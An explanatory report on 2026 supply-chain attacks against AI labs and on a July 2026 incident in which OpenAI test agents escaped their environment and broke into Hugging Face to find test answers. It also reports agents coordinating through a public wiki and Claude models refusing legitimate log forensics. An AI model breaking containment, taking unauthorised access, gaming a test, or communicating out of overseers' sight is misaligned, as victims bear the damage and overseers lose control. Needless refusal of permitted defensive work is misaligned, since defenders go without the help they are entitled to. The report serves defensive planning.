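Small labs are much more likely to face criminals than a top-priority state operation. In May 2026, malware from a criminal group called TeamPCP reached Mistral and the much larger OpenAI in the same week. The group had tampered with TanStack, a collection of open-source packages that programmers use to build websites and apps.

Developers and their automated tools download TanStack's packages more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The packages come from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. PyPI is the equivalent for Python, the language of most AI research. Packages often depend on other packages, so an engineer can install TanStack's code without knowing it.

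### How the malware spread

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises TanStack's own account of the attack. On 10 May, the attacker copied one of TanStack's open-source projects and proposed a change to the original, as anyone can. TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with more permissions than a stranger's code should have. The code then left infected files in a cache of files that the build system reuses to save time.

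The next day, TanStack's maintainers accepted unrelated changes, and the release system loaded the infected files. The malware ran while the system was testing the new release. It obtained a short-lived token that allowed the release system to publish packages, so the attacker didn't need a maintainer's password. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the malware published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

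When someone installed one of these versions, the malware searched their machine for credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and package libraries. It also tried to release infected versions of other packages the victim was allowed to publish, which made it a worm, or malware that spreads itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) reports 170 poisoned packages on npm and PyPI within five hours.

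Outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack versions about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack's own alerts had not caught them. The malware accidentally broke some of TanStack's tests, and TanStack said the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May | The attacker proposes a change to a TanStack project |
| 11 May | Malicious TanStack packages appear, and outside researchers spot them |
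| Night of 11–12 May | Malicious versions of Mistral's own packages appear |
| 12 May | Mistral publishes a security advisory |
| 13 May | OpenAI discloses that the malware reached two employee devices |
| Mid-May | TeamPCP offers Mistral's code for sale |
| 12 June | OpenAI's deadline for Mac users to update their apps |
| 26 August | Australian police arrest two alleged members of TeamPCP |
| 17 September | A new forum post offers Mistral's code for sale |

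The two people arrested in August were 21 and 23 years old. According to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026), Australian police believe the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole the credentials of over half a million users across a series of attacks. The charges are unproven and the group may have other members, but the May attack did not require a state's resources. In 2024, RAND's experts estimated that a criminal group attempting this kind of attack on an average technology company had a 60–80% chance of success.

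### What Mistral lost

The malware infected a Mistral developer's device, and the worm then published malicious versions of Mistral's software development kit (SDK), the code customers use to connect their programs to its models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) lists nine malicious versions on npm and one on PyPI. The npm versions were online for about three hours, as was the PyPI version, in the middle of the night in Paris.

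The npm versions were harmless because they tried to run a file that didn't exist. But when a program on a Linux machine loaded the PyPI version, the malicious code downloaded a second program that searched for credentials. Mistral told customers who had installed a bad version to clean the machine and replace every secret accessible from it.

Mistral said in the advisory that its investigation had found one affected developer device and no impact on its "global infrastructure". It didn't mention stolen code, and it closed the investigation on 14 May.

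Within days of the attack, however, TeamPCP advertised about 450 of Mistral's private repositories on a hacking forum. The group said the archive contained 5 gigabytes of code for training, testing and running models. It wanted $25,000 from a single buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish the archive if nobody bought it within a week.

Mistral then confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system", according to TechRadar. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

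The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a system for storing code may not count as global infrastructure, especially if another company hosts it. The advisory was also mainly meant to tell customers which packages to remove. But someone who read only the advisory would reasonably have concluded that the attackers got no further than one developer's device, so Mistral should have updated it to mention the stolen code.

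The sellers' figures are hard to verify. The listing offered no sample files, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, but it named repositories including "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which sounds like a bid for a customer's business. Some of the archive may be worth very little. Mistral already publishes mistral-finetune, so the internal version may be partly public, and another listed file, "xformers", shares its name with an open-source library from Meta.

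The archive is also much too small to hold a frontier model's weights, since 5 gigabytes is 0.5% of a terabyte. For the same reason, an egress limit would hardly have delayed the thieves. At 10 megabits per second, which would hold up a terabyte for nine days, copying the archive takes:

40,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes

The asking price was about $56 per repository. TeamPCP evidently didn't expect anyone to pay millions for Mistral's training methods, perhaps because the most useful ones weren't in the repositories, or because a legitimate competitor would be afraid to buy them. But at that price, almost any serious attacker could afford to buy the code instead of stealing it, since RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an OC3 group.

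On 17 September, somebody posted another offer, titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any new intrusion. The denial is plausible, because *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) points out that the code on sale closely resembled what the thieves took in May. A lab can't disable stolen code the way it can disable a stolen password, so thieves can resell the same files for years.

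### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a smaller loss. The malware reached two employees' devices and got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from the repositories, but no code or other information. It found no sign that anyone had used the credentials, reached customer data or altered its software.

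OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended the employees' login sessions, and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code and brought in an outside forensics firm, which it didn't name.

The repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Computers use these certificates to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done this, but it replaced the certificates and re-signed all its apps.

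Cancelling the old Mac certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps, so OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's approval system to reject new software signed with the old certificate, which meant Macs would block a fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. This was a sensible compromise, although it left a small risk for a month.

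After an earlier incident involving Axios, another popular package, OpenAI had begun to set employees' devices to refuse package versions that were too new. OpenAI said these settings would have blocked the download, but it was introducing them in stages and had not yet applied them to the two devices that the malware infected.

### What size explains

| | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Devices infected | One | Two |
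| Detection | No public account of who noticed or when | Own staff noticed, but the time is not public |
| Loss | Code from one system; sellers claim 450 repositories | Some credentials from some repositories |
| Effect on customers | Ten malicious package versions | Mac users had to update their apps |
| First disclosure | 12 May | 13 May |
| Repair | Bad packages gone within hours, but the code was still on sale in September | Credentials replaced at once, certificates within about a month |

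Both companies disclosed the attack quickly. Mistral's advisory was more useful to customers because it gave exact version numbers and signs of infection they could check for. OpenAI was more open about what the thieves had taken from the company. Customers may need both kinds of information, since businesses that use AI in the EU have legal duties of their own. *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* (Sharma) discusses what these businesses should keep on file after a supplier's breach.

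Being small did not make Mistral more likely to catch the malware. A larger company has more developers, and it takes only one of them to install the wrong package. Suppose each developer has a 0.5% chance of doing so during an attack like this one. The chance of at least one infection is:

150 developers: 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ = 53%

1,500 developers: 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰⁰ = 99.9%

A large lab should therefore expect an infection from every such attack and plan mainly to limit the damage. A small lab may escape infection, but one infected laptop could do it more harm if each developer can open most of the company's code. This may have happened at Mistral, where the attackers went from one device to hundreds of repositories, if the sellers' figures are right. The two affected employees at OpenAI could open only some of its code.

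But other victims don't fit this pattern. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, lost 3,800 internal repositories, about eight times as many as the sellers claimed to have from Mistral. Security Arsenal's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces that breach to an add-on for a popular code editor. The add-on had picked up the malware from TanStack. GitHub's security chief said there was no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside the repositories, but some of the repositories contained excerpts from customers' support requests, according to Notebookcheck.

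OpenAI's size didn't protect its code later in the year either. In September, security researchers, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, combined two flaws to get into employees' accounts and reach the company's internal repositories (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Comment Claude Opus 5 a aidé des chercheurs à accéder aux dépôts*).

A larger budget helps most after an infection. OpenAI could hire forensic investigators immediately and spare engineers to replace credentials and certificates across several operating systems. A lab with seven or eight security staff would struggle to do this while answering worried customers. Such a lab should sign a contract with an incident response firm in advance, because this attack hit many companies at once and the good firms may have been busy.

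A small lab can change settings faster than a large one. It could take less than a week to set a few hundred laptops to delay installing new packages, whereas OpenAI had to introduce the same change in stages, and the attack reached two devices before the change did.

The clean-up has to be complete, whatever the size of the company. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, missed one token when it replaced its credentials, which gave the attackers longer access to its private code, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The attackers then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. Grafana's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that they had reached only its GitHub environment, and the company hired the security firm Mandiant to check.

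The French security firm CrowdSec made a different mistake. It didn't remove a former employee's access to its code, which it could have done at no cost when the employee left. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that somebody used that person's token to copy about 170 private repositories.

### Cheap controls on outside code

The usual way to manage supplier risk is to check suppliers before relying on them. RAND asks labs to check the reputation of important software at SL1 and to review the security of each new supplier at SL2. TanStack would probably have passed both checks. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* describes it as a target that "did everything right on paper". All its maintainers used two-factor login, its publishing tokens were short-lived, and each release carried a signed record of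 where it had been built. The attackers used TanStack's real release system, so the malicious versions carried valid records too.

Other inexpensive controls would have worked better. The table compares some of them with RAND's levels for model weights. The middle column is a judgement based on how the attack worked.

| Control | Likely effect in May | SL2 or SL3? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting three days before installing a new version | Blocks the malicious versions, which researchers found first | Neither |
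| Using fixed versions of outside code until someone approves a change | Builds keep using the old, clean version | Neither, but in ISL3 |
| Turning off programs that run during installation | Stops the TanStack malware, but not Mistral's infected Python package | Neither |
| Keeping signing certificates in a key-management system | A thief who copies a repository doesn't get them | SL2, which requires this for encryption keys |
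| Removing old accounts and permissions | Closes the route into CrowdSec | SL2 |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen or forgotten token soon stops working | SL3 |
| A second person's approval for each release | The worm can't publish packages by itself | SL3, for sensitive code |
| A list of all installed software | Staff can quickly find every infected machine | SL3 |
| Separate build machines | Malware on a laptop, or in a stranger's code, can't reach the release system | Neither by name; ISL3 requires separate network zones |

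A lab could implement everything in RAND's SL2 list and still install the malware. Even SL3 doesn't specifically include a waiting period, the only control in the table that a victim has said would have stopped the infection. A lab can add one by changing a setting on its laptops, without the minimum of 24 security staff that SL3 requires.

Waiting also delays new versions that fix dangerous flaws. A three-day wait fits within SL2's seven-day limit for updating personal devices, but SL3 allows only two days for critical updates. The lab therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, and someone should examine each fix before approving it, because an attacker could label a malicious version as urgent.

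The three-day wait also works only if somebody else checks the package in the meantime. Otherwise, it just delays the attack. Security researchers check popular packages, and in May they took 20 minutes to find the malware. They might take weeks to notice malware that stays inactive at first or affects a package with few users.

Short-lived credentials have a similar weakness, because an attacker can use them before they expire, as the malware did with TanStack's publishing tokens. A one-hour expiry does stop someone who buys a stolen token a week later, but the lab should also restrict what each token can do and which machines can use it.

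Separate build machines would take the most work, perhaps several weeks for one engineer, compared with a day or two for the waiting period. The machine that publishes releases should never run code from strangers or share a cache with a machine that does, because that was how the attacker got into TanStack. Engineers' laptops shouldn't be able to publish packages.

OpenAI is also introducing software that checks where new packages come from. This would have missed the TanStack versions because their records were valid, but comparing packages with their public source code might have caught Mistral's. Datadog Security Labs reports that the security firm SafeDep found no release in Mistral's code repository matching the malicious Python version.

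None of these controls covers suppliers whose staff can access a lab's systems, such as the outside vendor in the Mythos incident at Anthropic, which Davies (2026) reported in April.

### Harm that spreads to other companies

TanStack's breach put Mistral at risk, and Mistral's breach then put its customers at risk. Economists call it a spillover when one organisation's security helps or harms another. Labs can also cause spillovers through their own tests, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face two months later.

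In an earlier theft, in February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The group claimed to have a terabyte of it, and Nvidia confirmed that the hackers had taken employees' credentials and some of the company's private information. Anthropic's Nova DasSarma said in an interview with 80,000 Hours soon afterwards that she thought the theft had done little to help Nvidia's rivals.

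That makes sense, because a competitor can't turn stolen files into a working chip without years of engineering and access to an advanced factory, and would also risk a huge lawsuit. But the theft did harm other people, because the leaked files included two old signing certificates that criminals soon used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. OpenAI replaced its own certificates in 2026 to prevent the same thing.

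The Nvidia case is only limited reassurance for an AI lab. Training code is easier to use than a chip design, because anyone with enough money can rent the computers to run it. A company in a country with weak courts also may not worry about being sued.

### Why one firm's security affects another's spending

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk also depends on what others do. Its model shows how two sensible firms can both end up with poor security.

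Suppose two identical labs share code, and a breach would cost either of them *L*. An unprotected lab has a probability *p* of a direct breach and a probability *q* of passing a breach on to its partner. A lab can pay *c* to prevent direct breaches, but this doesn't protect it from a breach that arrives through its partner. Each lab can suffer the loss only once.

If the partner is secure, a lab pays *c* if it invests and expects to lose *pL* if it doesn't. It should therefore invest if:

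*c* < *pL*

If the partner is not secure, the lab still faces an expected loss of *qL* after investing. Without investing, it faces *pL* from a direct breach plus *qL* from its partner in the cases where no direct breach has happened. It should invest if:

*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*

which simplifies to:

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

The limit is lower because money spent on preventing a direct breach is wasted if a breach would come through the partner anyway.

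Suppose *L* is $100 million, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.3. With a secure partner, a lab should spend up to:

0.1 × $100 million = $10 million

With an insecure partner, it should spend only up to:

0.1 × 0.7 × $100 million = $7 million

If protection costs $8 million, each lab's best choice depends on the other's. The table gives the expected cost to each lab, including any money it spends on protection.

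| | Lab B invests | Lab B doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A invests | A: $8 million, B: $8 million | A: $38 million, B: $10 million |
| Lab A doesn't invest | A: $10 million, B: $38 million | A: $37 million, B: $37 million |

If both labs invest, it costs each of them $8 million, and a lab that stopped would raise its own cost to $10 million. If neither invests, it costs each of them $37 million, and a lab that started alone would raise its own cost to $38 million. Both situations are therefore stable, but the second costs the two labs $74 million in total instead of $16 million.

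Subsidizing one lab could move both to the better outcome. If a government or a large customer paid slightly more than $1 million towards Lab A's costs, Lab A would invest even with an insecure partner. Lab B would then have a secure partner and would invest without help. The two labs could also sign a contract that commits both to invest.

The problem gets worse with more partners. Kunreuther and Heal find that in some situations the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. With ten insecure partners, each with the same separate 30% chance of passing on a breach, the limit in this example drops from $7 million to:

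0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ × $100 million = about $280,000

These results depend heavily on *q*, and 0.3 is high. At that value, an insecure partner is three times as likely to cause a breach at the other lab as to suffer a direct loss itself. That might be true of a popular supplier like TanStack, which attackers use mainly to reach other companies, but probably not of two ordinary labs. If *q* were 0.05, the lower limit would be $9.5 million, and both labs would pay the $8 million whatever the other did.

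The model also assumes that protection works only against direct attacks. Many of the cheap controls on outside code protect a lab from its suppliers, which reverses the result. If $8 million bought protection against both direct attacks and breaches through a partner, a lab with an insecure partner would avoid an expected loss of $37 million and have more reason to invest than a lab with a secure partner. Careless suppliers are therefore a reason for a small lab to spend more on such controls.

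*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to firms that are not identical. Suppose one of the two labs is ten times larger and would lose $1 billion in a breach, while everything else stays the same. It should spend up to $70 million on security even if the small lab is insecure, so it pays the $8 million either way. The small lab then has a secure partner and invests too.

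By contrast, if a breach would cost an open-source project's maintainers only $1 million, by the same formula they should spend at most $100,000 on security, even though the breach could cost a lab that uses their code $100 million. At *q* = 0.3, that lab's expected loss through the project is $30 million, so it would come out ahead even if it paid the project's whole $8 million security bill.

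## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers and has a few hundred staff, so the incident is a good test of how a firm of that size copes with a fast automated attacker.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a software server inside the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and went looking for them.

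### A weekend inside the network

| Date in July 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 8 – Thu 9 | Agents reach the internet | |
| Sat 11 | | Agents enter the production systems |
| Sun 12 | | Agents have administrator access to several clusters |
| Mon 13 | | Security team cuts the agents off |
| Thu 16 | | Company discloses the breach, attacker unknown |
| Fri 17 | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
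| Sun 19 | An alert reveals agents misbehaving in OpenAI's own network | |
| Mon 20 | Staff connect the two incidents | Company learns who the attacker was |
| Tue 21 | Company announces its role | |

Investigators traced the agents' activity back to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still on other companies' machines. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they then took less than 13 hours to get from one small program to administrator access on several clusters. An office that closes at 6 p.m. and opens at 9 a.m. is empty for 15 hours, so the agents could have done this on an ordinary weeknight before staff returned.

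The agents reached:

- 41 production "workers", the programs that process datasets, and full control of at least one production machine
- credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the private staff network and the company's messaging system
- four private code repositories, which they downloaded
- five datasets with answers to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with users' public models, datasets or apps, and checked that its published software was clean. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later report, the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

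The agents had write access to Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that the agents changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, but that it never reached production. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes in its code, which is consistent with OpenAI's account if the review looked only for changes that were still there.

Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents were looking for test answers. They had administrator access for about 40 hours before the security team cut them off, and a saboteur or thief with the same access could have done far more damage in that time.

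### Detecting and reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face uses language models to pick out the serious alerts from its security tools. The company said in its first disclosure that this system had flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. But it said in a later report that several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, which were given too low a priority, and that nobody had connected them in time. The AI system therefore helped Hugging Face discover the attack within days, but it didn't prevent the agents from gaining administrator access.

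AI was more clearly useful afterwards. Hugging Face had a record of about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. If a person needed one minute to understand each action, reading them all would take:

17,600 minutes ÷ 60 = 293 hours

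That is almost a full working week for a team of eight, while they also have to remove the attacker. Hugging Face said its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. The agents also decoded traffic that the attackers had disguised. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets recovered by this decoding. Without it, Hugging Face might have left many stolen credentials working.

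Hugging Face first tried to use Claude Opus and Claude Fable for this analysis. Both refused, because the logs contained many real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigation from hacking. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

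An AI lab has an advantage here over most firms of its size because it has its own models and the hardware to run them. But it should check in advance that one of its models will analyse attack logs, and keep a copy of that model on machines that would still work if the main cluster had to go offline. Rehearsing the incident plan would reveal a refusal like this before an attack.

### Which repairs a small firm could afford

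The right-hand column is a judgement about a firm of 300 people with seven or eight security staff.

| Hugging Face's repair | Within a small firm's means? |
|---|---|
| Closing the flaws in its dataset processing | Yes, once somebody has found them |
| Rebuilding the compromised machines | Yes, if it can reinstall them automatically |
| Replacing stolen credentials, then others as a precaution | Yes, but it could occupy several people for days |
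| Stricter limits on what can run on its clusters | Yes, with a few weeks of one engineer's time |
| Blocking programs from the service that hands out a machine's cloud credentials | Yes, mostly a change of settings |
| Urgent alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day | Yes, with a rota |
| Outside forensic specialists | Yes, but expensive without a contract signed in advance |

The alerts may be the best value. They take far less staff time than round-the-clock monitoring, because eight people sharing a rota each have to keep a phone nearby only one week in eight. A rota is useful only if the software gives the right alerts a high priority, and a failure to do that was part of what went wrong at Hugging Face.

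Prevention would have taken even less effort. Noze points to three ordinary mistakes that turned a limited break-in into a serious one. Someone had accidentally given a shared account full administrator rights over several clusters, a key for signing login tokens was stored where a compromised program could read it, and a working key to the private staff network was stored in another exposed place. An engineer at a small lab could look for all three in a few days. Hugging Face draws a similar lesson in its report: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

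### Who paid for the test

From 13 July until OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. The public found out from OpenAI's statement, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Until it knew, the company had to treat the agents as a hostile attacker. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. More than 130 people besides the four authors put their names to its technical report, a large share of a company this size, though they may not all have worked on the response.

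The two companies made the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of its breach. A small victim has little chance of tracing an attacker through other companies' machines, so it depends on the source of the attack noticing and admitting it.

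OpenAI then helped with the investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's report. It also admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme that lets defenders use more of its models' hacking capabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the collaboration.

OpenAI used 3 million hours of GPU time to examine more than 7 billion logs in its own clean-up. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this GPU time would be worth $4 million to $15 million. Even the lower figure is more than the average yearly security budget that IANS Research found at smaller companies, so a small lab whose models escaped from a test might be unable to afford to find out what they had done.

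Others suffered less harm. During the incident, the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They also took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, though Modal said its own platform was not compromised. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used a wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks.

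### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later, and the agents entered Hugging Face four days after that.

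OpenAI acknowledges that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise at the time how much it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page review, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

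Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, two of which hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Google and Meta models got into other companies' systems in 2026 too.

A small lab that tests its models' hacking skills could cause the same kind of harm. In a company of 300, the person who notices an agent on the internet is more likely to know the person running the test and can alert them sooner. But the lab may have only one person on call, who would have to decide late at night whether to cancel an expensive run. The lab can make that decision easier with a rule that any test stops as soon as an agent reaches a system it shouldn't, and restarts only after somebody outside the testing team agrees. It could also leave the most dangerous tests to an outside evaluator with a better-isolated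 network.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His central claim is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law.

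The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had responded openly, with detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

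Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. Neither remedy is designed to compensate Hugging Face. But the case could help small firms if it makes labs take more account of the harm their tests do to others. A legal penalty would correct some of the underspending that the interdependent security model predicts.

A victory for California would also affect small labs that run risky tests. A large lab can pay for lawyers and months of investigation, but a lab of 300 people might have to stop development to answer subpoenas.

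### Three researchers and Claude

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from one of the world's best-funded labs and used a lot of computing power, so a test by Hacktron AI, a small security firm in India, is better evidence of what a small group of attackers can do with a model anybody can pay to use.

Three Hacktron researchers reached an internal OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). They used Claude to develop an attack on the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. A separate flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them into an employee's account, which had access to the code. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had got in, and stopped there. They didn't examine the source code, according to *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

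Claude Opus 4.8 found the first flaw but couldn't build an attack that worked reliably against the forum software's standard settings. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers had a working attack overnight. The system became vulnerable to this team without any change at OpenAI.

Hacktron's three-person team worked for three days, or nine working days of effort, which is less than the several weeks RAND allows an OC2 attacker. The attack was harder than this comparison suggests, because the team are skilled professionals who had begun looking for flaws at AI companies a few months earlier. They also reached only code, not weights, although the Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026).

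OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500. A small lab could avoid this route of attack at almost no cost by hosting its forum separately and not letting staff use their work accounts on it.

### Does AI favour a small defender?

AI helps attackers partly because they can try so many more things. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* suggests that an agent can try 500 routes where a human hacker might test five. If a fraction *s* of routes work, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is:

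1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

| Share of routes that work | 5 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% |

A firm that was fairly safe from the human hacker would have to close 99% of its working routes to be equally safe from the agent. That sounds hopeless for a team of eight, but the formula assumes that nobody reacts to the failed tries. Suppose one route in 200 works, and each try also has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that automatically cuts the attacker off. The attacker's chance of getting in first is then roughly:

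0.5% ÷ (0.5% + 1%) = 33%

This figure stays about the same however fast the agent works, because a faster agent also sets off alarms faster. But automatic cut-offs sometimes block legitimate users. A small lab could tolerate this more easily on the cluster that holds its weights than on the service its customers use.

Raising an alarm may not require new technology. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing detection rules already target the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face, though it made that comparison after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Hugging Face's experience also suggests that getting an alert is easier than recognising its importance.

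Defenders can also use AI to find the working routes first. They have some advantages, since they can give a model their source code and let it test their systems for weeks without having to hide. There are some encouraging numbers:

- In 2025, an AI tester from the start-up Xbow reached first place on HackerOne, a service through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).
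- The maker of the software server that OpenAI's agents escaped through credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in it, as Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes. Every firm that uses the server can benefit from the fixes.
- Hacktron's three researchers exposed a bug that affected dozens of other major online services besides OpenAI's forum. OpenAI has since made Hacktron a partner in finding flaws in its systems.

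These results show that small teams can find flaws with AI, but they are much weaker evidence on whether small firms can fix them. Hacktron's attack relied on a flaw in an image-processing tool that had been fixed about a year earlier. The forum software had not adopted the fix, so OpenAI's forum remained vulnerable. A small lab that receives 200 accurate reports from an AI tester and has time to fix 20 is only slightly safer, especially if it doesn't choose the most serious ones.

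Defenders also benefit from access to strong models. If they get a new model a few weeks before everyone else, they can search their systems for flaws before attackers do. Hacktron's overnight success with Opus 5 shows how useful that head start could be. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Delangue's call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Willison similarly argues that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

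The objection is that a lab can't easily tell a defender from an attacker, and a programme open to everyone would also admit criminals. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Checking who is asking is a reasonable compromise if small firms can pass the check without a dedicated legal team. These firms also need to apply before an attack, whereas Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after its breach.

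For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when a small firm has left ordinary mistakes in place. It probably helps a well-run small firm more than a large one, because the small firm is shorter of staff. SL2's 21-day limit for fixes on production systems is far too long when three people can build an attack overnight. A team of eight can't fix everything within hours, but it could fix the systems that face the internet that quickly if the lab keeps their number small.
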